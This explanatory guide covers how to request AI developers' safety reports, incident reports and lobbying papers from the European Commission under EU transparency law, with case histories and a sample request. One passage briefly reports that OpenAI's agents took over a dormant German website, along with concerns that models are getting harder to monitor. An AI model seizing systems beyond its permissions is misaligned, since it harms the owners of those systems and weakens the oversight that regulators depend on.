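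Participants should all use the same wording, ask about their own posts, and keep the full reply. If, in response to the same request, the developer searches for one participant's sentences but tells another that this is impossible, the second has good evidence for a complaint. Participants should avoid mentioning compensation at the start, given the Court of Justice's ruling on abusive requests.

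Nobody appears to have published the results of a campaign of GDPR access requests against a language model developer. Such a campaign could plausibly show which websites the company used, and it would press the company to build a better search. It would not produce a safety evaluation or an internal risk assessment, however many people joined. A requester who wants those documents has to find a public body that already has them.

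## How to request documents from the European Commission

Developers send the Commission a lot of information that they don't publish. If a model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, its developer must notify the Commission and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies that signed the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice also give the AI Office their full safety frameworks and model reports, normally by the time a model goes on the market. The Office probably received more information in response to the formal requests it sent in August 2026.

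People can request all of this under Regulation 1049/2001, though the Commission has several grounds for refusing. In 2025 it released 28.5% of requested documents in full and 48.7% in part, and refused 22.8%, according to the European Commission's *Application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026). Those figures cover requests on every subject, and requests for a company's confidential files will probably succeed less often.

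### Who can apply, and where

The European Commission (2024) set out its current procedure in an annex to the rules of procedure it adopted that December. The annex provides only for applications from EU citizens, residents and organisations, but an American reporter can ask a colleague in the EU to apply. Any document the Commission releases to one applicant becomes available to everyone. The Commission publishes released documents on EASE, its online request portal, or a similar site, so it is worth searching there before applying.

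Being outside the EU also makes it harder to challenge a refusal. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* describes how the campaign group asked for documents from merger cases in 2024 and received none. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, could not accept the group's complaint because the group is not based in the EU, but she opened an inquiry on her own initiative.

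Applicants can use EASE or write to the department concerned, which for the AI Office is the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). The Commission will not process an application unless it includes the applicant's real name, country of residence and postal address.

### Describing a document you have never seen

An application has to define a subject and a period, but it does not need the document's title. "The model report for [model]" is precise enough, and the system card or published summary may give a date. The Commission also publishes minutes of its managers' meetings with lobbyists, which can mention a letter or presentation.

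An applicant who doesn't know which documents exist can first ask the Commission what it has on a subject. The European Ombudsman (2025) explains in a guide to the regulation that institutions must help people identify documents, for example by giving them a list.

If a request is too vague, the Commission asks the applicant to clarify it, and the deadline does not start until the Commission has enough information. If the applicant does not provide that information within seven working days, the Commission treats the application as withdrawn. The Commission also refuses requests that would require it to create a new document. For instance, it would not compile a table comparing six developers' test results, but it would have to consider a request for such a table if its staff had already made one.

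The Commission counts a text as its own document only once the responsible official has approved it as ready to send, which excludes most drafts. The European Ombudsman does not always accept this definition. Its *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with two requests* covers a case in which someone asked for drafts of a law on construction products and the Commission replied that it held none. The Ombudsman found maladministration, meaning that the Commission had acted improperly, but such findings are not legally binding.

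The Commission automatically deletes emails after six months unless staff have registered them. Anyone who wants the AI Office's correspondence about a new model should therefore apply within a few months of its release.

Documents from outside the Commission count as received only if the sender intentionally delivered them. This could matter for model reports, because the Code requires developers to give the AI Office "access" to them. If officials read a report on the company's own system, the Commission might reply that it never received a copy. No court has decided whether that reply would be valid.

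EU courts presume that an institution is telling the truth when it says it does not have a requested document, but an applicant can rebut that presumption with evidence. In the best-known example, a *New York Times* reporter asked for text messages between Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the head of Pfizer. The General Court of the European Union (2025) annulled the Commission's refusal. As Privacy International recounts, the reporter had shown that the messages existed, and the Commission had no plausible explanation for failing to find them. Someone requesting a model report could likewise point to the Code and to the company's public statements that it follows the Code.

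### Sample wording

This request asks for one report and the correspondence directly connected to it:

> Under Regulation 1049/2001, I request access to the following documents about [company]'s model [name and version], dated between 1 September and 31 December 2026:
>
> 1. the Safety and Security Model Report that the company gave to the AI Office;
> 2. the message sent with it;
> 3. any letter or email in which the AI Office commented on the report.
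>
> If an exception covers part of a document, please release the rest. If you refuse a document, please identify it and explain how releasing it would cause harm. Disclosure is in the public interest because [the specific risk, who faces it, and what the report would show].
>
> I am a citizen of [EU country] and live in [country]. My postal address is [address].

The dates matter because the Commission searches only for documents that existed when it registered the application. A narrow request also avoids negotiations over workload. When a request covers a very large number of documents, the Commission can propose a smaller selection. If the applicant rejects every option, the Commission can reduce the request on its own, but it must explain why.

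Requesting the report and the correspondence separately can be sensible. The Commission's rules do not allow it to send a late reply in batches, so one difficult document can delay the rest. However, dividing a huge request into 20 small ones won't work, because institutions can consider the combined workload of the requests.

### From registration to court

The Commission has 15 working days to reply, counting from the day after registration, and can take another 15 if the request is complex or bulky. For example, in *AI Act presentation*, the lawyer Schmalenberger (2025) asked for slides that the Commission had already shown to members of the European Parliament. The Commission registered the request on 12 September 2025, so its reply was due on 3 October. On that day it extended the deadline to 24 October because it needed to consult other departments, and it then released the slides.

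A refusal takes longer to challenge. The table assumes that the Commission uses both extensions and closes for three working days at Easter.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The applicant sends the request |
| 12 January | The Commission registers it |
| 2 February | First deadline; the Commission extends it |
| 23 February | Extended deadline; the Commission refuses |
| 2 March | The applicant sends a confirmatory application, which the Commission registers that day (the last day to send it is 16 March) |
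| 23 March | Deadline for the final decision; the Commission extends it |
| 16 April | Extended deadline; the Commission refuses again |
| 16 June | Last day to go to court |
| 16 April 2029 | Last day to complain to the Ombudsman |

Responses are often late. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho said in October 2026 that some institutions miss these deadlines by months or even years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudswoman calls for overhaul of outdated public access to documents law*. If the Commission misses the first deadline, the applicant can make a confirmatory application at once. If it misses the second, the application counts as refused.

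Applicants who use EASE should log in regularly. The Commission treats a reply as delivered on the 16th working day after sending it, even if nobody has opened it. The applicant then has 15 working days to submit a confirmatory application.

A **confirmatory application** is a request for the Commission to reconsider a refusal. The Secretariat-General, a central department, makes the new decision with the agreement of the Commission's lawyers. The applicant does not have to give reasons but should answer each ground for refusal and explain in full any public interest in disclosure. They can't request additional documents at this stage.

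Asking the Commission to review a refusal is usually worthwhile. Of the documents it reviewed after such requests in 2025, the Commission released 19.5% in full and disclosed more of another 46.3% than it had at first. Applicants presumably contest weaker refusals more often, so the chances of obtaining an AI developer's trade secrets are probably lower.

After a second refusal, the applicant can choose between the Ombudsman and the General Court. A complaint to the Ombudsman is free and needs no lawyer. Her staff can read the disputed document, but she can only recommend its release. In 2025 she closed 104 complaints about access to the Commission's documents and found maladministration in eight. The General Court can annul a refusal, but the applicant needs a lawyer and has only two months to bring the case. The *New York Times* won its case three years after its reporter's request.

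### The main grounds for refusal

To refuse a request, the Commission must show that releasing the document would foreseeably harm a particular interest. The document's connection with a sensitive subject is not enough. The Commission must also consider releasing any parts of the document that would not cause that harm.

The exception for **commercial interests** most obviously applies to a developer's files. It can cover trade secrets, know-how and contract terms, so the Commission can probably withhold a description of an unpublished training method. It can't use the exception for facts that the company has already made public. The European Ombudsman also considers that a wish to hide information about defective products is not normally a legitimate commercial interest. An applicant could make the same argument about a test in which a model's safeguards failed, unless the result would also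 reveal how to defeat them.

The exception for **investigations** protects the Commission's ability to establish the facts. EU case law defines an investigation as a structured and formal procedure for collecting and analysing information. A formal case against a developer would fit this definition. The AI Office's informal "technical compliance dialogues" fit it less well, but no court has decided whether they qualify.

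The Commission can withhold a document to protect its **decision-making** only if it shows that disclosure would seriously undermine that process. While a decision is pending, the exception can cover any document connected with it. Afterwards, the exception covers only opinions for internal use. That might include a colleague's advice to the head of the AI Office, but not a developer's test data. In March 2026 the General Court ruled that the Commission had acted partly illegally when it withheld member states' deliberations on approving active substances, according to Notre Affaire à Tous' *Tribunal de l’Union européenne, 25 mars 2026, ClientEarth AISBL c. Commission européenne* (2026).

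None of these three exceptions applies if there is an **overriding public interest** in disclosure. A general wish for transparency is not enough, and neither is a private need, such as evidence for a lawsuit. The Ombudsman's guide gives the safety of a medicine as an example of a public interest. The closest equivalent for AI would be evidence that a widely used model gives dangerous medical advice. The applicant still has to explain why the public needs the document itself, especially if the company has published a summary.

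**Public security** is a harder obstacle. Model reports may assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. The Commission must withhold any passage whose release would endanger public security, however strong the public interest in disclosure, and courts give it wide discretion in judging that risk. An applicant who mainly wants to know how the company decided that the model was safe could offer to exclude the technical details of these assessments from the request.

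Applicants can also expect names to be blacked out. Protection of personal data accounted for more than half of the exceptions the Commission applied to initial requests in 2025. Applicants can often save time by agreeing in advance to have names removed, unless they need to know which officials took part.

### What the company can do

When the Commission consults the company that wrote a document, it must allow at least five working days for a reply. The Commission can skip the consultation if it clearly must refuse access or if disclosure would clearly do no harm. The company can't veto disclosure, and if it doesn't reply, the Commission decides without it.

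If the Commission wants to release a document over the developer's objections, it must tell the developer and wait ten working days. The developer can use this time to ask the General Court to block the release. Developers have the money to sue, and a lawsuit could delay the release until the model is obsolete. An applicant can make an objection less likely by citing passages that the developer has already published.

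### The general presumption of non-disclosure

For some types of document, the Commission can presume that releasing any document of that type would cause harm, without examining each one. This lets it withhold much more than an ordinary exception does, because it doesn't have to release even the harmless parts.

The presumption comes from competition law. In 2010 the Court of Justice accepted such a presumption for state aid files in a case about Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau, a German glassmaker. The state aid rules did not let the company that received the aid see the Commission's file, and they would have served little purpose if it could have got the same file through a document request. The Court accepted a similar presumption for merger files in 2012, in a case about Agrofert.

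The December 2024 rules put these and other presumptions in a standing list. The list includes procedures under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the conduct of the largest digital companies. Privacy International objects that no court had recognised a presumption for either law, although an internal briefing described the whole list as codifying existing case law.

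**The list does not mention the AI Act.** But it is not exhaustive, and the entry with the two digital laws also covers "comparable administrative procedures". The Commission could reasonably argue that a formal case against a model's developer is comparable to a DSA case, because in both it can demand information and impose fines. The argument is less convincing for a model report that a company files routinely, without being accused of anything. The Commission also could have named the AI Act, which was already in force when it wrote the list. No EU court appears to have decided whether any presumption covers AI Act files.

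The Commission may well apply a presumption against disclosure even where the courts have not yet recognised one. Privacy International has seen internal guidance under which officials do this for files from certain kinds of ongoing investigation, refusing access without examining each document. The European Ombudsman (2026) has resisted this approach, finding in May 2026 that the Commission's refusal to release a risk report by X on the basis of a presumption was maladministration.

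Once OpenAI's duties under the DSA begin in January 2027, the Commission may hold documents about ChatGPT in both DSA and AI Act files. The list expressly covers only the DSA files, so applicants should ask for documents that OpenAI supplied under the AI Act.

An applicant can contest a presumption by showing that it does not apply to the document, for example because the investigation has ended. The December 2024 rules mention only an overriding public interest as a ground for overcoming the presumption, but they can't remove the other arguments the courts allow. Courts do not presume that commercial information is still sensitive after five years. This will not help much with AI Act files until 2030, since the duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025.

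### Challenges to the December 2024 rules

Two court cases seek to overturn parts of the rules. The campaign group Access Info announced the first in *Joint legal challenge filed against European Commission's new access to documents rules* (2025). It brought the case with the transparency campaigner Emilio De Capitani and Päivi Leino-Sandberg, a law professor in Helsinki. They argue that the Commission can't use internal rules to restrict a right that the EU's Charter and legislation guarantee. They object to the longer list of presumptions, the narrower definition of a document and the deletion of text messages.

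In *‘WARNING. Confidential documents. Not to be disclosed to anyone’ (Part 1)*, Leino-Sandberg (2025) draws on requests she made for her research and describes growing resistance from the Commission.

The environmental law group ClientEarth (2025) sued in September 2025, after the Commission rejected its request to repeal the rules. Neither case seems to have produced a judgment by early December 2026, so the rules still apply. In October, media and press freedom groups asked von der Leyen to revoke them, in a letter that appears in PEN International's *European Union* (2026).

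If the court annuls the list, the older presumptions for competition files will remain in force because they come from case law. The Commission could still argue that AI Act files deserve similar treatment, but it would have to persuade a court without relying on the list.

### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the AI Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in that work. It protects trade secrets and source code in particular, along with investigations, public security, and criminal or administrative proceedings. Articles 53 and 55 apply this duty to the documents developers provide under those articles.

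The article does not mention Regulation 1049/2001, and no EU court appears to have decided how the two apply together. The European Ombudsman notes that institutions handling a document request must consider confidentiality rules in other laws, and that such rules often support a general presumption against disclosure. The Commission can therefore argue that Parliament and the member states meant developers' files to stay confidential. It can also argue that companies will share less about dangerous capabilities if they fear publication.

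Applicants can reasonably respond that Article 78 requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes Regulation 1049/2001. The interests that Article 78 protects also largely match the exceptions in that regulation, so the Commission can protect them by examining each document. In the merger case, the Court relied on detailed rules about who may see the file and how officials may use it, whereas Article 78 is much more general. A single article on confidentiality is unlikely to make every page from a developer secret, including pages the developer has already published.

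The courts will probably interpret the two laws so that both can work, as they did in competition cases. They could accept a presumption for open enforcement cases and require an individual assessment of routine filings. Even if they accepted a broad presumption, the Commission would not have to use it. In a 2020 case about clinical studies (C-175/18 P), the Court of Justice held that institutions may examine the documents individually instead.

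Article 78 concerns information that authorities *obtain*. The AI Office's own letters, meeting notes and internal assessments fall outside that wording, except where they repeat what a company told the Office. An applicant who expects resistance to a request for a model report may therefore have more success requesting the Office's comments on it.

The article also requires authorities to delete data they no longer need, so a document may be deleted while a requester waits for the trade secret in it to become obsolete. The Ombudsman has found that an institution should not destroy documents while it is handling a request for them.

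### Environmental information

Regulation 1367/2006 (the Aarhus Regulation) gives applicants a stronger right to environmental information. The procedure and deadlines are the same, but the Commission must interpret the exceptions more narrowly. Environmental information includes facts about energy, waste and emissions that affect or are likely to affect the environment. The energy used to train a model should therefore qualify, if the AI Office has asked the developer for it.

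The right is strongest for information on emissions into the environment, because the public interest in disclosure legally outweighs a company's commercial interests. Investigations into possible breaches of EU law remain protected. There is a good argument that a developer's estimate of the carbon dioxide from a training run counts as emissions information. The argument is weaker for a figure for electricity use alone, because the emissions depend on how the electricity was generated. No court seems to have ruled on either kind of figure for an AI model.

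Companies' files can also contain environmental information, and the Commission sometimes protects them too readily. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's refusal to release documents about a lithium mine's application (*Commission’s refusal to give public access to lithium mining project application*, 2026).

An EU measure from 2024 classifies figures on the environmental performance of individual data centres as confidential commercial information, the journalism group Investigate Europe reported in April 2026. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had proposed nearly identical amendments. The Commission copied their text almost word for word, according to Privacy International's account of the investigation. Lawyers the journalists consulted thought the measure appeared to conflict with the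 EU's own transparency rules and with the Aarhus Convention, the international agreement behind the Aarhus Regulation.

The Commission is likely to cite the clause if someone requests the figures for a particular data centre. The applicant can reply that the clause is in a delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts to fill in the details of a law, and that such an act can't override a regulation by the Parliament and the Council. No court appears to have tested this argument. The applicant could strengthen it by asking for emissions data as well as energy use, including any data on the exhaust from a site's diesel generators. Even a successful request would give figures only for the whole building, which may run thousands of customers' programs as well as train a model.

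## What document requests have obtained

Requests to the Commission have produced a fair amount of material on what AI companies want from officials, including meeting records, position papers and answers to consultations. Nobody appears to have obtained a developer's confidential assessment of its own model's risks. The closest precedent is a dispute over a risk report by X (formerly Twitter). The Commission has refused to release that report since 2023.

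### X's risk report

The DSA requires very large platforms to assess each year the risks their services pose, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and to send the Commission a report. An independent auditor checks each platform. The platform must publish its risk report within three months of receiving the audit report, but it can remove confidential information first.

The Commission received X's first risk assessment report on 14 September 2023. On 26 September Alexander Fanta, a journalist at the investigative outlet Follow the Money, asked for a copy through AsktheEU, a website that forwards requests to EU institutions and publishes the correspondence. His request, *X's DSA risk assessment* (Fanta, 2023), described the document in one sentence. The Commission refused access on 8 November, citing the protection of X's commercial interests, and Fanta made a confirmatory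 application the next day. He compared the report to a health inspector's report on a restaurant, arguing that users also need to know what a service does to protect them.

The Commission's answer was due on 30 November 2023 but came on 20 June 2024. In December 2023, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X, partly because of the report. In its answer, it argued that a general presumption of non-disclosure covered the whole case file, so it did not have to examine the report individually, although no formal investigation had been open when the answer was due.

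Fanta complained in September 2024 to the European Ombudsman, whose staff read the report. X published a redacted version that November, on the last day the DSA allowed and more than 14 months after the Commission had received the original. Fanta thought X had removed key parts. In her *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, dated 3 November 2025, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to examine the report individually, including the parts X had removed, and to give specific reasons for anything it still withheld.

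The Commission rejected the recommendation. Anjinho closed the case on 7 May 2026 with a finding of maladministration (European Ombudsman, *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access*, 2026). The Commission still has not released the report, so the public has only the version X edited.

### What the Commission and the Ombudsman disagreed about

The Commission relied mainly on an analogy with competition law, where the courts already accept a presumption against disclosure for merger and state aid files. Like competition law, the DSA limits file access to the parties, requires professional secrecy, and lets the Commission demand information, inspect offices and impose fines.

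The European Ombudsman replied that the competition rules contain nothing like the DSA's duty to publish risk reports. Platforms have this duty even when the Commission is investigating them, so lawmakers apparently didn't think publication would ruin an investigation. Since a platform must eventually publish most of the report, the whole report can't be confidential.

The two institutions also disagreed about who should decide what is confidential. In its reply to the recommendation, the European Commission objected that early release would bypass the DSA's timetable and could deprive a platform of its right to remove sensitive passages. If the platform didn't answer a consultation, officials would have to judge for themselves which passages might expose security weaknesses, and the platform might sue.

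The Ombudsman pointed out that Regulation 1049/2001 already requires institutions to make such judgements. If the risk of getting no answer were a good reason to refuse, no institution could ever release a document that someone else wrote. Her argument is clearly the stronger one. The Commission's objection about timing was more reasonable, but it was no longer persuasive once X had published its own version. The Commission still would not examine the missing passages. It said only that it had not contested X's redactions, without explaining why they were justified.

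The Commission also feared that platforms and informants would become reluctant to cooperate. The Ombudsman thought this unlikely for platforms, because they must supply the information and risk a fine if they don't.

The Commission took a narrow view of the public interest. It argued that wanting to understand the risks of using a platform is a private interest, and that many private interests do not add up to a public one. It also considered itself best placed to serve the public interest in enforcing the DSA. By that reasoning, hardly anyone could show an overriding public interest in disclosing a safety document. The European Ombudsman replied that crimes such as identity theft and sexual violence, which large platforms can make easier, harm society as well as individual victims. She added that the rapid development of AI tools makes timely information about these risks more important.

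### How far the X case helps with AI Act documents

The Ombudsman's strongest argument mostly doesn't apply to AI developers' documents. Developers don't have to publish their incident reports or their answers to the AI Office, and the Code of Practice calls for them to publish at most summaries of their model reports. The Commission can therefore argue that lawmakers wanted the public to see platforms' risk reports but not developers' files. In this respect, a model report is more like a merger file than X's report was.

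Her other arguments apply to any document because they come from Regulation 1049/2001 itself. The Commission must form its own view of what is confidential, whatever the developer says or fails to say. It must also consider a specific argument about public safety.

The strength of the argument about cooperation depends on which document is requested. A developer can be fined for failing to report serious incidents or answer formal information requests, so for those documents it is in the same position as X. But signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, so the Commission could claim that companies would abandon the Code if model reports became public. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because those companies would still have to prove some other way that they comply with the Act.

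The X case will soon be a direct precedent for ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI's duties under the DSA start in January 2027 and include a yearly risk report on that function. If OpenAI takes as long as X did to publish its first report, the public will not see it until about March 2028. Anyone who asks the Commission for it sooner can cite the Ombudsman's decision, though the Commission will probably refuse again.

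The European Ombudsman has also accepted a refusal based on a presumption against disclosure. Her December 2025 *Decision on the refusal by the European Commission to give public access* concerned correspondence with Romanian authorities about the country's annulled 2024 presidential election. The letters belonged to two DSA investigations. The EU courts had never recognised a presumption for such investigations, she noted, so her staff read the letters. They contained operational details that the Romanian authorities had not expected the Commission to share. She concluded that even an individual examination would have justified the refusal, and she found the applicant's arguments about transparent elections too general.

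A detailed incident report from an AI developer could also be withheld, particularly if it explains how someone broke into a computer system. An applicant would have a better chance of obtaining the parts that describe the harm and what the company did afterwards.

In the Romanian case, the Commission also gave no list of the documents it withheld, claiming that the list itself was confidential. Under EU case law, an institution that relies on a presumption must normally still list the documents, because the applicant can't contest the presumption without knowing what it covers. During the Ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission agreed to describe the letters in general terms but never said how many there were, which the Ombudsman regretted. Applicants should ask for a list in their first request and again in the confirmatory application.

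A pending case concerns documents even more like those the AI Office holds. Someone asked the Commission for TikTok's answers to a formal information request from November 2024, an order to preserve data, and reports by third parties. The Commission refused to release any of the documents it held, again relying on a presumption. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in January 2026, according to her office's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents*, and does not appear to have published a decision. Her view will matter to anyone who wants the answers that AI developers have been sending since the AI Office made its first formal requests in August.

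A lawsuit by the developer would give the Commission another reason to refuse a document request. Bill Batchelor, a lawyer for ByteDance, TikTok's owner at the time, asked for papers on the Commission's decision to designate the company a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act. ByteDance challenged the designation in court. The EU General Court ruled in *Batchelor v European Commission* (2026) that the exception protecting court proceedings covered the papers (Comte, 2026, *ByteDance’s lawyer sees request for DMA documents rejected by EU judges*). A developer that receives a large fine under the AI Act will very likely sue, and the Commission could then use this exception for at least part of the file.

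### Developers' files since August 2026

The Commission has publicly confirmed that it holds at least one incident report from a developer. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson on the report, which concerns a dormant website that OpenAI's agents took over. The spokesperson would not say when the Commission received it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about another incident, known as RubyGems, but had received no formal report.

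More material will probably follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a news report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where those incidents affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These statements help applicants describe what they want. Someone who requests the report on the German website can cite the spokesperson, which makes it hard for the Commission to reply that it has no such document. If someone requested a RubyGems incident report, the Commission would probably reply, truthfully, that it has none, unless OpenAI has filed one since. Applicants could avoid that problem by requesting correspondence with OpenAI about RubyGems.

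Nobody seems to have published a request for any of these documents, or for a model report. This doesn't mean the Commission would refuse one. A request from mid-September that needed a confirmatory application could easily still be open in early December, even if the Commission met every deadline. Some applicants may also have used the Commission's own portal, where outsiders can't follow a pending request.

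### Lobbying papers and consultation responses

Requests about AI policy have been more successful, partly because a company that lobbies the Commission is not under investigation and usually reveals less about its technology. The best-known result is a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022, while they were working on the AI Act. TIME magazine published it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023).

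OpenAI argued in the paper that GPT-3, the model behind its products at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself. It opposed an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if people could mistake their text or images for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions. When the article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world and calling for AI regulation.

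The amendment was not in the version of the Act that the Parliament approved in June 2023. The documents show what OpenAI asked for, but they do not show that lawmakers dropped the amendment because of OpenAI's lobbying. Microsoft and Google had also been lobbying for lighter rules on general-purpose systems.

TIME also used the Commission's records of two meetings with OpenAI, in June 2022 and on 31 March 2023. Another applicant waited much longer for what seem to be the same records. In *Exchanges with OpenAI*, da Silva asked DG CONNECT on 4 May 2023 for its correspondence with the company and its meeting records. The department sent her more than a dozen identical apologies for missing a deadline. She made a confirmatory application in September and received eight documents some time after 10 November. Their titles suggest that they included records of both meetings, which TIME had described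 in June.

The eight documents also included a meeting request and OpenAI's answers to two public consultations. None of their titles mentions the September 2022 paper. Someone looking for a company's lobbying papers should therefore ask more than one department, and ask by name for any document a journalist has already quoted. Officials have probably examined that document before, so they have less excuse for delay.

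In April 2023 a non-governmental organisation asked for everything the Commission's trade department had sent or received about the proposed AI Act over two years. It got no reply until it went to the European Ombudsman. In August the Commission identified 14 documents. It released three in full and seven with personal data removed, withheld parts of two more, and refused two entirely. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* explains that the Commission feared fuller disclosure would weaken the EU's position in trade talks, including negotiations on digital trade at the World Trade Organization.

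In September 2024 the Commission released more of the four disputed documents because some of the talks were over. The applicant was satisfied, but the AI Act had become law by then. The Commission is most likely to release sensitive documents about a proposal once lawmakers can no longer change it, when the documents are less useful.

Consultation responses should be the easiest documents to get. In 2024 the Commission consulted the public on general-purpose AI to prepare for the Code of Practice, and warned contributors that it might publish their answers. In January 2025 two academics asked for all the responses, and the Commission proposed that they narrow their requests. Gorwa, in *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, narrowed the request to the 22 responses from developers of general-purpose models and, after two reminders, received 19 files, some of which were probably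 cover letters.

In *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, Veale describes a more difficult request. The Commission first questioned whether he could apply from London, because its December 2024 rules exclude most people outside the EU. It later handled his request, and he chose 15 documents, mainly from public authorities. Eight of the files he received lacked attachments, which in many cases contained the whole response. He made a confirmatory application in September 2025. In November the Commission registered his January request again under a new number, then extended the deadline to 22 December and missed it.

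Another researcher asked in December 2025 who had taken part in drafting the Code of Practice and what they had proposed. The Commission had about 1,000 feedback forms on the drafts and wanted the researcher to choose 15 documents. The researcher objected that the law sets no such limit, and later received several batches of files. Fifteen documents may be enough for a journalist who wants to know what one company and its lobby groups asked for, but they are too few for a study of how hundreds of organisations influenced the Code. An academic should explain this at the start and offer to limit the request by type of organisation or chapter.

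The Commission also buys AI for its own staff, and its purchasing records are easier to obtain than its files on developers. Zorloni (2026) asked in June for documents on GPT@EC, the Commission's internal AI tool. The files he received included a cloud computing contract, several order forms for software, and a document on AI guidelines. Such files are useful for learning what the Commission bought and on what terms, but a software contract contains little information about how the supplier trained or tested its model.

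### Requests about particular AI systems

The most important court case over a request for documents about an AI system concerned iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that tested whether software could detect lies from travellers' faces at the border. In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician, asked the EU's Research Executive Agency for documents on the project, including its legal and ethical assessments. The agency released some documents and withheld much of the rest to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved.

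The General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favor in December 2021 (T-158/19). It held that the agency could withhold assessments of the particular technology, including its ethical risks, but not general discussion of the law and ethics of lie detection software, which did not reveal the project's own work. The court accepted that the public has an interest in debating such software, but thought that publishing the research results would satisfy that interest. Breyer appealed to the Court of Justice and lost in September 2023 (C-135/22 P).

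The iBorderCtrl ruling is a bad precedent for anyone requesting a model report, because such a report is almost entirely about one product. It carries more weight than the X decision, since the courts' rulings are binding and the Ombudsman's findings are not. An applicant can still point out that iBorderCtrl was an experiment, so the court could expect researchers to publish their results. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people already use the leading AI models, and nobody has to publish the full model reports.

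Requests about the American non-profit Thorn produced information on lobbying. Thorn sells software that finds child sexual abuse material online, partly with machine learning, and it supported a 2022 Commission proposal that could force messaging services to scan for such material. Journalists at Balkan Insight spent seven months trying to get the Commission's emails with Thorn and received a series of them in September 2023, after the Ombudsman intervened. The emails showed that officials worked closely with Thorn and helped it meet representatives of the member states. They were much less useful for judging how often the software wrongly flags innocent pictures.

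In a national case, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government on 11 September 2025 to provide the source code of BOSCO, a program the government developed. Electricity companies use it to check whether customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, a transparency group, had asked for the code in 2018 and found that the program was turning down people who were entitled to the discount. Two lower courts had sided with the government, which cited intellectual property and security.

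The Supreme Court reasoned that citizens must be able to check software that helps decide their rights. That argument applies well to other programs that governments use to allocate benefits, but much less well to a commercial language model. The Spanish state owned BOSCO, so disclosure didn't threaten a private company's trade secrets. The program also applies fixed rules that a programmer can read. The judgment rests on Spanish law and doesn't bind the EU institutions, and the Commission is unlikely to have the code or weights of a developer's model.

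### Delays and the call for reform

In its first decision on its AI Act papers, the trade department released three of 14 documents in full and nine in part, and refused two. That was fairly close to the Commission's overall results for 2025. The Commission's results don't show how much of a partly released document the applicant could read, since officials may have removed one name or nearly every page.

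They also don't show how long applicants waited. If the Commission uses every extension, it has a total of 60 working days, or about three months, to handle an initial request and a confirmatory application. In several of the cases above, it took much longer.

| Request | Date | What happened | Time since the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade department's AI Act papers | April 2023 | First release in August 2023, wider release in September 2024 | 4 months, then 17 |
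| Exchanges with OpenAI | 4 May 2023 | Eight documents after 10 November 2023 | More than 6 months |
| X's risk report | 26 September 2023 | Final refusal on 20 June 2024 | Almost 9 months |
| Consultation responses (Veale) | 7 January 2025 | New reply overdue on 22 December 2025 | More than 11 months |
| Letters with Romanian authorities | 13 January 2025 | Final refusal in July 2025 | About 6 months |

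These cases are probably worse than average, since people are more likely to complain about a slow reply than a quick one. But the delays extend beyond AI. In 2023 Anjinho's predecessor, Emily O'Reilly, found that the Commission's systemic delays amounted to maladministration and took the unusual step of sending the European Parliament a special report about them.

Anjinho called for an overhaul of Regulation 1049/2001 in October 2026. The law dates from 2001, when officials wrote fewer emails and did not text chief executives. The X case suggests two useful changes. A penalty for late replies would discourage the Commission from waiting until it has a better reason to refuse. The power to order disclosure, which Ireland's Information Commissioner has over Irish public bodies, would have let the Ombudsman settle the case without a lawsuit.

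Neither change looks likely soon. Only the Commission can propose a new regulation, and it would be proposing stricter rules for itself. Many members of the Parliament thought the revision it proposed in 2008 would reduce public access, and the Parliament and the national governments never agreed on a text.

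## Researchers' access to platform data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA sometimes lets researchers get data directly from the company that runs an online service, without waiting for the Commission to obtain it. It applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Three additions in August 2026 brought the total to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Article 40 therefore applies to an AI developer that runs one of these services, and it can also apply to a model that runs inside one, as Grok does on X.

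### Which AI services the law covers

ChatGPT is the only stand-alone chatbot on the list, and the Commission designated it as a search engine. Many of its answers involve no search, and it is unclear whether researchers can request data about those. The Snapchat designation suggests that they may not be able to, because it covered the social network but not the messaging service. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see an argument that the chat function is one. While this remains unsettled, a request about ChatGPT's search answers is safer.

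Article 40 covers Grok because it is a feature of X, which has been designated a very large online platform since 2023. The Commission is investigating X over the risk of Grok producing sexual images of people without their consent. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that X's report admits AI features can make such images cheaper to produce, but mostly discusses images made elsewhere. Researchers studying Grok should therefore name it in their data access applications and not rely on X's account of its risks.

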